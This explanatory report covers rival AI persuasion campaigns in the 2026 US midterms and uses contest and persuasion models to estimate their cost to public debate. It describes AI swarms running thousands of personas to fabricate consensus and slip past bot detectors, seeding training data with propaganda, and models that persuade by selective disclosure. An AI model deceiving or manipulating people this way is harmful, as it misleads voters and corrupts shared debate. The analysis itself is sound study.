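# Rival AI persuasion campaigns and their effect on shared public debate

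## What automated advocacy agents are and what a shared information space can lose

An automated advocacy agent is an AI system that writes, targets and adapts messages to persuade people of a position its operator has chosen. Political campaigns, governments and pressure groups can run these agents, and opponents can target the same people at the same time. Researchers disagree about how this competition affects public debate, whichever side wins.

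The 2026 Senate race in Texas came close to such a contest. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, and John Cornyn, the sitting senator, were competing for the same voters in the Republican primary. In January, Paxton's campaign paid for a 40-second AI-generated clip of Cornyn dancing with a Democratic candidate. In March, Cornyn responded with an entirely AI-generated video attacking Paxton's private life and donors. Deseret News (2026) reported that Paxton's clip disclosed in small print that AI had made it, while Cornyn's had no such notice.

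An advertisement is fixed once it airs, though, and viewers cannot ask it questions. The same newspaper described a system closer to an agent. In a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a Democrat-aligned group hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters. A language model trained on the candidate's record and positions answered anyone who texted back. If Paxton and Cornyn each used such a system to text the same list of phone numbers, they would be running the kind of rival campaigns this report examines. A documented example is hard to find, perhaps partly because of secrecy. Vendors told NPR, for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), that their clients are reluctant to go public.

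A shared information space is a place where many people read and post and none controls what the others see, such as a social platform, a docket of public comments on a proposed rule, or a search engine's answers. Text messages are a borderline case because each exchange is private, but rival campaigns still compete through them for the same voter's time and belief. Symmetric deployment means that both sides use agents of similar ability and budget.

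### What language models add to older bots

Older political bots worked by repetition. An operator wrote a slogan, a script posted it from many accounts on a schedule, and the platform's ranking software counted the volume as interest. The repetition also exposed the bots, because detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that bots using language models no longer need to repeat themselves and are therefore harder to detect.

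The most obvious thing these agents add to campaign messaging is conversation. The startup Convos set out to replace texts that its co-founder described in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* as a "big block of information followed by a link" with a conversation about whatever the voter asks. A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a person still writes the opening text, and the model takes over once the recipient answers. The Democratic candidate Shamaine Daniels was already using an AI caller named Ashley to phone likely primary voters in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley made thousands of calls, disclosing that it was an AI tool and then answering questions about Daniels's platform in several languages.

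An agent with memory can use what a voter has told it in later messages, and the campaign can pool voters' answers to learn which complaints come up most. Memory also makes lasting personas possible. A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a history and a manner, under which an agent or operator posts. A human operator can keep a handful of personas consistent, but Schroeder and colleagues expect one adversary to manage thousands, each with its own slang and posting rhythm, which defeats detectors that search for copies.

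The remaining addition is adjustment to feedback. Campaigns have long tried two versions of a message on two groups and kept the better one. An agent could run such trials continuously and pass each winning version to every other agent on its side. This is still more forecast than record. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, arrange the possibilities on a ladder:

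- people use AI to write, translate or vary political messages;
- people direct many accounts, each with its own synthetic persona;
- agents respond to engagement and change messages or targets with less supervision;
- agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, which the paper treats as speculative.

They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models to come first. The Texas advertisements belong on the lowest rung of the ladder. The texting agents are harder to place. They adapt to each voter, as on the third rung, but they usually speak for one named campaign rather than through many personas.

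### Why both sides might deploy agents and regret it

Two campaigns with equal resources may each have to decide whether to run agents. If agents win a campaign votes when its rival has none, and keep it from losing votes when its rival has them, then each campaign does better with agents whatever the other does, so both run them. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither campaign can gain by changing only its own choice.

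An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. If the two campaigns' agents offset each other, the result of the vote is the same as it would have been without them, and both campaigns have paid for them. Both would prefer that neither had agents, but if only one stops using them, it loses votes to the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gains by informing on the other, though both would serve less time if both kept silent.

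The argument holds only if agents help the side that runs them. If voters punish a campaign for using AI, holding back can be the better choice whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma.

The contest model, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, also counts only what the campaigns lose. Readers make no choices in this game, but damage to the shared space falls on them. A contest could therefore ruin both campaigns while leaving readers unharmed or even better off, or it could waste little of the campaigns' effort while harming everyone who has to read the output. The model can be used to estimate the campaigns' waste, but readers' losses need to be measured separately.

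### Six kinds of damage and how to measure them

Damage to the shared space means a loss to all its users, including supporters of the winning side. It can take at least six forms.

- **Wasted attention.** Researchers can count the messages each person receives, the time they take and the share that the person found worth having. Averages mislead here. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, Schroeder and colleagues note, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, so a small group can bear most of the cost.
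- **Less accurate beliefs.** The cleanest test assigns people at random to see one campaign, both or neither, then asks factual questions with known answers. A shift in opinion is not enough, since people can be persuaded of true things. For search answers, auditors can put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and count the falsehoods. One such audit, which Drozdiak (2026) described in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, got chatbots to cite a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.
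- **Misread public opinion.** Here the test compares what people think others believe with what a representative poll finds. The main worry is synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts that one operator controls. Every single post might be accurate and the impression of numbers still false. Journalists and officials can misread opinion too: Schroeder and colleagues warn that in countries where only a minority is online, observers may take a manufactured consensus among the connected for the view of the nation.
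- **Blocked decisions.** A group that needs a majority can fail to reach one, which is deadlock, or reach it late. Both are easy to count in a laboratory. Outside it, the nearest measures are the time an agency needs to work through public comments and the number of proposals that stall, and many other things affect those.
- **Lower trust.** Surveys can track trust in platforms, media and fellow users, but they have to repeat the same question over time. A Marist survey from March 2026, quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That records an expectation at one moment and cannot show a fall. Some distrust is also deserved, so a good measure asks whether people still believe reliable sources more than unreliable ones.
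- **Fewer distinct views.** Researchers can group posts by the argument they make, count the groups, and check how much of the audience goes to the largest accounts. The independence of the views matters as well as their number. A crowd's average guess can beat an expert's only if its members judge separately, and a thousand personas with one operator amount to one judgment.

Any of these losses can occur without the others. Two honest agents that argue at length could leave voters better informed but exhausted. A flood of near-identical comments might change no beliefs and still delay a regulator for a year. Vote shares don't measure any of these losses, so evidence that rival campaigns leave vote shares unchanged shows very little about whether the losses have occurred.

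The choice of comparison matters just as much. A space with two rival campaigns may be healthier than a space with one but worse than a space with none. People who defend competition between advocates tend to make the first comparison, and people who fear an arms race tend to make the second, so they can reach opposite conclusions even when they agree on every fact.

### What campaigns were doing in late 2026

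AI texting grew quickly in the 2026 US midterms. The firm Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026; by July it was about halfway to that goal, according to NPR. Another firm, Vector Political, had sent two and a half million texts that year and counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. In West Virginia, Ace Parsi, a Democrat who described being "personally pretty against AI", used texting agents in an uphill race against a Republican congressman (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Parsi's stated reason was to make people feel heard, not fear of a rival's agents, so the decision does not seem to be an example of the prisoner's dilemma.

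In Wisconsin, more than a million voters got a text and a little over 10,000 conversations followed, roughly one for every hundred people. Vector's ratio of conversations to texts is about the same. For nearly everyone on the list, then, an advocacy agent is one more unanswered message. One Ohio voter told NPR of receiving up to five political texts a day and being unable to tell who sent them. Some people in the trade also object. The co-head of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, warned that a bot can give false information or be led into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Firms that sell older methods have a commercial reason to give such warnings, but the risk is real. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in its first message.

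Advertising is better documented. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, put known spending on ads made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million in late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September its figure was just under $80 million, across 164 ads. The October total was $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the vote, a count by the journalism institute Poynter reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That multiple implies spending of about $60,000 in 2024, so it shows little more than that spending started from almost nothing. The totals are probably too low, because trackers rely on disclaimers, press reports and what they can spot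 themselves, and 69% of the ads in the September list had no disclaimer.

Spending on AI ads was also lopsided. In September, pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83% of it and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14%, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In Poynter's later count, Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads. Lack of funds does not explain a gap that wide, since all Senate advertising over two weeks of the autumn came to $267 million on the Republican side and $196 million on the Democratic side, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). A better explanation, from Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), is that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' dislike of them would make the technology a liability. If they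 are right, fabricated video does not meet the condition that the prisoner's dilemma depends on. Texting may be different, since Democratic campaigns were willing to use it.

Drozdiak reported in October that Russia, China and Iran were also running influence campaigns aimed at US voters, though it was unclear whether they were using the AI methods already seen elsewhere. Russian operators targeted lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, Chinese operators targeted particular races, and Iranian operators tried to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. Because these campaigns focused on different subjects, they were not rivals in the sense needed here, unlike the French and Russian networks that had earlier fought each other on Facebook in the Central African Republic.

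People still do much of the work in the influence operations that investigators have seen inside. OpenAI closed accounts behind a Russian operation that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that real employees, who apparently did not know who employed them, had written much of what the centre published. *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (CNA, 2026) reports that a separate Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets then ran under false bylines.

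Symmetric deployment is therefore, so far, mostly an assumption of the models. Theorists have good reason to make it, because it separates the effect of the contest from the effect of one side's advantage, but few cases in the 2026 record fit it. Equal budgets might not make two campaigns equally effective either. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could simply offset malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage over nuance and scrupulous operators will not impersonate or deceive. Two ordinary parties with similar scruples would be more evenly matched.

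### Four views of the contest

Four positions divide the debate over what happens when both sides do deploy.

- Rival deployment damages the shared space whoever wins, because each side has reason to keep adding messages and all users bear the cost.
- Competing advocates inform the public, because each has a motive to bring out the facts that the other would leave out.
- Rival campaigns largely cancel out and change little, because people are hard to persuade and opposite pushes offset each other.
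- The rules of the space decide the outcome, because ranking, identity checks and limits on posting determine which kind of message pays.

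## The view that rival deployment does damage whoever wins

People who hold this view expect the public to end up worse off than if neither side had run agents, even if the side with the better case wins. They have to explain how agents harm a conversation and why two campaigns that can foresee the harm would run them anyway.

### How a swarm fabricates agreement

Schroeder and colleagues give the fullest account of the harm in a January 2026 article in Science. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

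Suppose an operator wants people to think that most of the country opposes a new rail line. Agents join unrelated groups, such as a parents' forum, a hunting club and a left-wing reading circle, and raise the same complaint in each group's own idiom. Other agents like the posts. Someone who belongs to two of the groups sees the complaint in both, apparently by coincidence. Schroeder and colleagues hold that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so this person is likely to be impressed and may repeat the complaint. Once real people are spreading it, deleting the agents' accounts no longer removes it. The apparent spread across political camps matters a great deal, because most readers would discount a complaint that came from only one party.

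The article mostly deals with a single attacker. If a second, equally capable swarm builds just as broad a consensus in favour of the rail line, readers see two apparent majorities. Those who believe both are real misjudge public opinion, and those who believe neither may also stop believing their actual neighbours.

Several other harms in the article would also probably be at least as great with two swarms as with one. Once people suspect that much of what they read is machine-written, they trust all users less, and some retreat to private groups, which may be more civil but show them fewer opposing views. Readers and ranking software fall back on fame, follower counts and verification badges, so ordinary participants lose their audience. People accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. Fabricated text also gets into the training data of later language models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda"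 network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, appears to exist for that purpose.

Schroeder and colleagues make these claims conditionally, expecting the worst harms where platforms reward coordinated posting and engagement matters more than authenticity. Platforms also lose money if users leave in large numbers, so they have a reason to step in, though probably only enough to keep people engaged. Schroeder and colleagues concede that the Russian operation of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and suggest that this was partly because of the limits of human labour. The mechanism is plausible and parts of it are already visible, but the scale of the harm is a forecast.

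### Why well-meant swarms may not help

Schroeder and colleagues consider a "symmetrical arms race", in which honest groups run swarms too. They note that these groups would be at a disadvantage, because outrage travels further than nuance and scrupulous operators will not deceive. They also warn that if defensive agents post indiscriminately, human voices could disappear into synthetic content, which is the collapse that the defenders wanted to prevent. They would therefore let such agents act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

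These points support different conclusions. If deception and outrage give hostile operators an edge, the worse side tends to win, which is a reason to care who wins. The worry about volume applies even when the defenders fully match the attackers, so it supports this view more strongly. It does not explain why campaigns would send so much, but holders of this view can draw on a model from economics to explain that.

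### The contest model

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the model in 1980 to study people who spend money to win political favours. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, introduces the model with the example of two parties advertising to voters.

Let V be what winning is worth to each campaign and c the cost of one message. If a campaign sends x messages and its rival sends y, the campaign wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is

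V · x/(x + y) − c · x

The campaign keeps adding messages until one more would raise its expected winnings by exactly what the message costs. One more message adds V · y/(x + y)², so the campaign stops where

V · y/(x + y)² = c

The rival's condition is the same with x and y swapped. Both can hold only if x = y, which turns the condition into V/(4x) = c. So each campaign sends

x = V/(4c)

messages, spends V/4, and wins half the time. It would also have won half the time if both had kept quiet. Between them the campaigns have spent half the value of the prize to stay where they were.

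Suppose two evenly matched campaigns compete for a prize worth $1,000,000. At $1 a message, each sends 250,000 messages and spends $250,000. If AI agents cut the cost to a tenth of a cent, competition leads each campaign to spend the same $250,000 on 250 million messages, and each still wins half the time. In an electorate of one million, the average voter then receives 500 messages instead of half a message.

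The prisoner's dilemma is easiest to see if each campaign can only stay out or spend the $250,000. The table gives a campaign's expected gain after costs.

| | Rival stays out | Rival spends $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign stays out** | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Campaign spends $250,000** | $750,000 | $250,000 |

Whatever its rival does, each side expects $250,000 more if it spends. So both spend and expect $250,000 each, though each would have expected $500,000 if neither had spent.

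The top-right and bottom-left figures depend on the formula's assumption that a side sending any messages is certain to beat a side sending none. In a real election, sending more messages doesn't guarantee a win. But each side would still be tempted to deploy agents if their effect were much weaker. If an unanswered agent campaign raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $10,000 to its sponsor, enough to buy ten million messages at a tenth of a cent each.

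### When the sides are unequal

Suppose winning is worth V₁ to one campaign and V₂ to the other. Measuring x and y in dollars, the two stopping conditions become V₁ · y = (x + y)² and V₂ · x = (x + y)². Solving them gives total spending of

V₁ · V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

Total spending stays the same if the two sides swap stakes, so it makes no difference to readers which side cares more. With stakes of $1,000,000 and $250,000, the campaigns spend $200,000 in total, which still buys 200 million messages at a tenth of a cent each. The side with the larger stake pays $160,000 of that and wins 80% of the time. In general, total spending is between half the smaller stake and all of it, so a flood of messages requires both sides to have substantial stakes, though not equal ones.

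The view also depends on messages being cheap for both sides. Suppose both campaigns value winning at $1,000,000, but only one has agents, while the other relies on volunteers at $1 a message. Corchón's formula for unequal costs then gives about one million messages in total. The side with agents wins 99.9% of the time and spends only about $1,000, because its opponent cannot afford to match its volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns of a similar outcome, in which campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases or better human advocates. Giving both sides the same agents would make the contest fair again, but in this example it would also raise the total to 500 million messages.

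Unequal stakes weaken the claim that both campaigns would welcome a ban on the contest. Two equal campaigns would, but Corchón shows that a campaign whose stake is more than about 2.41 times its rival's does better with the contest than without it. In the example with stakes of $1,000,000 and $250,000, the stronger campaign expects a net gain of $640,000, compared with $500,000 if both stayed out and a coin toss decided the result. It therefore has no reason to agree to a truce, although its readers would still want one.

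### How much the number of messages matters

In the model so far, doubling a campaign's messages doubles its odds of beating its rival. Tullock's general version adds an exponent r, which measures how strongly message volume affects the outcome, and the chance of winning becomes xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). When r is zero, the number of messages makes no difference, and when r is very high, the side that sends more almost always wins.

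For r up to 2, each of two equal campaigns spends rV/4. With the $1,000,000 prize, that is $125,000 each at r = 0.5 and $500,000 each at r = 2, when their combined spending equals the prize. Above 2, the formula would require each campaign to spend more than it can expect to win, so each would prefer to drop out. But if one did, the other would cut its budget to almost nothing, and the first would want to come back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that the players then draw their budgets at random from a probability distribution, and that their combined spending is on average no more than the prize.

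Laboratory results fit the model fairly well. In a 1989 experiment that Baye and colleagues reanalysed, pairs of people competed for a prize worth $8. At r = 1, each pair spent 56% of the prize's value, against a predicted 50%. At r = 3, they spent 84%, which is consistent with the corrected theory but far below the 150% that the experimenters thought the theory predicted. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys which report that people in other experiments also often spent more than the equilibrium amount. None of these players used AI agents, and nobody has a good estimate of r for political messaging.

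The view that rival campaigns cancel out depends on people being hard to persuade. If they are that hard to persuade, r seems likely to be low, but this would protect readers less than one might hope. At r = 0.1, each campaign spends only $25,000, a small waste relative to a million-dollar prize, but at a tenth of a cent per message that still pays for 25 million messages per side.

### Reading time as a common resource

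The contest model leaves out the reader, and adding one makes the outcome worse for everyone. A person can open only so many messages a day, so each new message lowers the chance that any other will be read. The sender pays for the message but not for the attention it takes from other senders. Economists compare this with overfishing, where each crew ignores the fish it takes from the rest of the fleet.

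Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, concluded from this that when messages cost little to send, a tax on sending them can benefit all the senders. As an invented example, suppose twenty groups campaign about farm subsidies and twenty about rail fares, and a farmer and a commuter each read ten messages a day. A group gains $1 when the right person reads its message and 5 cents when the wrong person does.

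- At 1 cent a message, all forty groups write to both people, since a one-in-four chance of earning 5 cents just covers the cost. Each group expects to clear about 24 cents.
- With a tax of 2 cents on top, writing to the wrong person no longer pays. Twenty messages reach each reader, the chance of being read rises to one in two, and each group clears 47 cents after paying the tax.

Readers also gain, because everything they now open concerns them. It is more efficient for senders to do the sorting, since they already know what is in their messages and readers would have to open each one to find out.

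Van Zandt's model fixes the reader's capacity, but *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) lets readers decide how many messages to open. Readers cannot tell good messages from bad before opening them, so they judge by the average and stop when opening another would take more effort than the average message is worth. Senders keep sending until the value of being read, multiplied by the chance of being read, falls to the cost of sending a message. When sending gets cheaper, senders add messages that are less valuable to them. If those messages are also worth less to readers, the average falls, so readers open fewer messages and miss some they would have wanted.

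Congestion in this model causes four losses: the cost of sending messages that nobody opens, the time people spend on messages they didn't want, the benefit readers would have gotten from good messages they missed, and the benefit the senders of those messages would have gotten. When there is congestion, a small charge on sending raises the total benefit, though the least valuable senders drop out and lose. If readers are opening everything and are willing to open more, a small subsidy raises the total benefit instead.

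The case for a charge depends on whether readers are already ignoring messages. About 46% of American bulk mail went unopened when Anderson and de Palma were writing. In the 2026 texting campaigns, only around one recipient in a hundred replied, which suggests congestion, although people do read texts they don't answer. The model also implies that congestion disproportionately affects the recipients senders value most. In an election, those are the undecided voters in close races, whose judgment matters most to the result.

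Readers can lose far more than the amount the senders are competing for. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. Political messages are presumably worth more to their readers than spam, so the same ratio should not be assumed for them, but the spam estimate shows that a sender's budget is a poor guide to the damage.

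AI may lower the average quality of messages as well as raise their number. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model a market in which AI replaces labour in making poor content but only assists it in making good content. Poor content becomes almost free while good content stays expensive, and the market settles at what they call a polluted equilibrium. The producers in their model seek profit rather than votes, but a campaign choosing between one researched answer and a thousand quick ones faces similar costs.

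The farmer and commuter example doesn't fit two campaigns that want to reach the same undecided voters. A charge can still help them if somebody returns the money, one of two conditions Van Zandt gives; the other is that senders know enough about their readers. In the contest above, a charge of 99.9 cents would raise the cost of a message from a tenth of a cent to $1. Each campaign would again send 250,000 messages and pay $250,000, nearly all of it in charges. If each got its charges back as a lump sum that didn't depend on how much it sent, its net cost would be only $250. Readers would receive 500,000 messages instead of 500 million.

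### Which conclusions survive without the assumptions

The contest model makes four doubtful assumptions: that the prize is fixed, that campaigns can send as many messages as they like, that nobody punishes them for it, and that readers learn nothing from the messages.

A bitter campaign can make office less worth having, for instance by leaving half the country convinced that the winner cheated. If every message from either side reduces the value of winning by a tenth of a cent, campaigns behave as though each message cost a tenth of a cent more. At the low price above, this halves volume to 125 million messages a side. Campaigns therefore hold back to protect what they are fighting over, but not to spare readers, so they send fewer messages but don't stop. A loud campaign can also raise the value of winning if it gives the winner a stronger mandate. If each message adds more to that value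 than it costs to send, campaigns have no reason ever to stop, and when a message costs a tenth of a cent, it has to add very little.

If the prize is not fixed, the claim that spending stays the same whatever the price of persuasion no longer holds, and neither do most predictions about who gains. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas study contests in which the players' efforts change the reward, and find that a player with higher costs and less to win sometimes comes out ahead of a stronger opponent. Long-run effects are even harder to predict. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites that reshape public opinion, each knowing that the other will get its chance later. In this model, cheaper persuasion can make the public more or less polarised, depending on whether the elites prefer opinion that is easy to move or opinion that their rival will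 struggle to reverse.

A limit on volume weakens the argument much more. If neither campaign may send more than one million messages, both send exactly one million, since each would like to send more. At a tenth of a cent per message, they spend $1,000 each instead of $250,000 and still win half the time. The limit eliminates both the wasted spending and the flood of messages, so the campaigns themselves should welcome it. But it has to apply to the whole campaign, because a limit per account does little against an operator with thousands of personas. This is why the view that the rules of the space decide the outcome emphasizes identity so much.

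A softer limit would make each extra message harder to send than the last, as when a platform gets stricter with accounts that post a lot. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize that equal rivals waste as (1/γ) · (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of rivals and γ measures how steeply total effort rises with the volume of messages. Two rivals waste half the prize when every message takes the same effort (γ = 1) and a quarter when total effort grows with the square of volume (γ = 2). The waste increases with the number of rivals, reaching 90% of the prize for ten rivals when every message takes the same effort.

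A penalty on each message reduces volume but leaves the campaigns no better off. If each message carries an expected penalty of one cent because it adds to the risk of detection, its full cost rises from 0.1 to 1.1 cents and volume falls from 250 million to about 23 million messages a side. Each campaign still loses $250,000, most of it now in penalties. A single large penalty for using agents at all can end the dilemma. In the table above, an expected loss of more than $250,000 makes staying out the better choice whatever the rival does. Voters' dislike of fabricated attack videos may already act as such a penalty for some Democratic campaigns.

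But penalties deter only operators who mind being caught. Schroeder and colleagues note that some attackers may welcome exposure, because news of a manipulation campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign itself. A candidate with a reputation to protect would stop, but an anonymous operator abroad might not. Penalties would then turn a symmetrical contest into a lopsided one, with fewer messages but a worse set of people sending them.

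The assumption that messages tell readers nothing matters most to whether the competing effort counts as "waste". In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) derive the same formula for winning with an audience that does learn. In their main example, a court case, each side pays to find evidence, and the judges compare its strength and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If the two sides are unsure which way the judges initially lean, then under certain conditions each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The truth also affects the outcome, since it can make one side's evidence more convincing for the same money. The derivation assumes that the judges take evidence at face value, without asking who produced it or why.

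In the symmetric case, the campaigns' incentives are unchanged and each still spends V/4, but the money may not be wasted, because voters may decide better after hearing both sides. The view that competing advocates inform the public starts from this possibility, but it also requires readers who can keep up. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) finds that firms competing for attention can leave consumers knowing less by overloading them with information. In the million-voter example, each side reaches a quarter of the voters if a message costs $1, and reaches every voter 250 times if it costs a tenth of a cent. A voter could learn something from the first few of those 250 messages but is unlikely to open the rest.

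## The view that competing advocates inform the public

In court, the prosecution and defence each look for what the other would leave out, and the judge hears both. People who expect rival AI campaigns to inform the public reason in a similar way. An agent working for one candidate can find the weak point in the other side's claim and show it to voters within seconds. Economic theory offers surprisingly strong support for this hope, but it relies on demanding assumptions about readers and evidence.

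### Facts that one side would rather hide

Suppose a senator's campaign can publish or withhold the senator's attendance score, which runs from 0 to 100, but cannot alter it. Voters who hear nothing might assume an average score of 50. Every senator above 50 then publishes, so voters infer that those who stay silent score below 50, or 25 on average. Senators above 25 now publish too, and this continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent. Voters learn the truth here without any rival campaign, because they treat silence as a sign of a low score.

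This requires suspicious voters who know that the campaign has the score. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that with a less sophisticated audience, competition can make up for the missing suspicion if the parties' interests are opposed enough. When voters overrate a senator, the challenger gains by publishing the score, and voters need only read it. This protection fails if the challenger cannot get the score or has a similar one to hide.

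### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that it can be cheaper to motivate two partisans to find evidence than one neutral investigator if pay can depend only on the final decision.

In an invented example, a council can build a road, build a railway or do nothing. Looking for evidence in favour of each project costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time. The council builds a project if it sees evidence only for that project, and does nothing if it sees evidence for both or neither.

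- A neutral investigator gets a bonus whenever the council builds something. One search gives a 30% chance of the bonus, and two searches give 42%, because a second discovery can cancel the first. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $833 to make it worthwhile. The average payout is $350.
- Two advocates each get a bonus only if the council builds their own project. Searching raises an advocate's chance from zero to 21%, so a bonus of about $476 is enough. The average payout for both together is $200.

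If searches succeeded 60% of the time, a second search would lower the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%, so no bonus of this kind would work. Better search tools, including AI, could therefore strengthen the case for advocates. Campaigns fit the model well because their reward is the election result. The model fits newspapers and universities less well because their staff often have other reasons to look at both sides.

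### The prosecutor and the defender

*Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, contains the best-known example of strategic investigation. A prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation before knowing its result, and the judge knows which one was chosen.

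With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% needed to convict. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. No test can produce more convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty.

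The judge understands all this and knows that half of the flagged defendants are innocent. But the investigation is useless to the judge, who would reach the right verdict just as often, 70 times out of 100, by acquitting everyone.

The same economists later added a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can also investigate freely. If this lawyer acted alone, they would investigate nothing and everyone would go free. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) showed in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that the truth comes out when both lawyers are present.

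For example, the defender can respond to the prosecutor's 60 flagged defendants by adding a test that proves just one of them guilty. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, which is just under half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can then add a test that clears one innocent person. Now 29 of the remaining 58 are guilty, which is exactly half, so the judge convicts them all.

The same thing happens with any group that mixes guilty and innocent people whom the judge cannot tell apart. The defender gains by separating out the innocent if the judge would convict the group, and the prosecutor gains by separating out the guilty if the judge would acquit it, so no mixed group remains in equilibrium. Once both lawyers run tests that reveal everything, neither can gain by changing tests, because the other's test still reveals everything.

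| Who investigates | Convicted, per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| **Prosecutor alone** | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| **Defender alone** | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| **Both** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In this example, two advocates serve the judge better than one, and also better than none.

A lone AI persuader is a realistic worry. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had language models try to change another model's stance, and found that revealing part of the information often worked better than revealing all or none of it. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, considered a person guessing the answers to several yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the answers are independent,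 the person does no better with the AI's help than without it, like the judge with the lone prosecutor.

### What neither side wants to reveal

Competing advocates reveal only the facts that at least one of them wants known. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a variant of the trial in which the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the open question is whether the CIA got the confession through torture. Both lawyers want to keep terrorist groups from learning about the CIA's methods. If they care enough about this, there is an equilibrium in which neither reveals anything and the judge learns nothing.

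Their example of two competing firms is closer to an election. A buyer does not know whether both products are bad, both are good, or only the second is good. The buyer learns for certain from the firms' advertising whether the second product is better, but if it isn't, the buyer may never learn whether both are good or both are bad. Voters could likewise learn which of two candidates is better without learning that both are poor. For example, if both campaigns take money from the same industry, neither has much reason to mention it.

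The effect of competition also depends on who has access to the evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition generally has no predictable effect on how much information advocates reveal. It reliably helps if each side can, on its own, add any further information to what the others have revealed. That condition fails when only the incumbent has access to a ministry's files, because the challenger cannot supply what the incumbent leaves out.

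### Competing AI systems with different biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied this line of thought to AI systems. In its model, a user, Alice, must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. Several AI systems have relevant information, but their providers all want different things from her choice. Each provider first fixes a conversation rule for how its system will reply to anything Alice might say. Alice knows these rules, questions every system privately, works out what the answers imply and acts.

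One example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goal is good treatment for the patient, but it also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the systems' interests cancels out the favouritism and leaves the doctor's own goal. The doctor can therefore benefit even if none of the systems is trustworthy.

In general, let u(a, y) be Alice's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff. The condition is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and some constant c make

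w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

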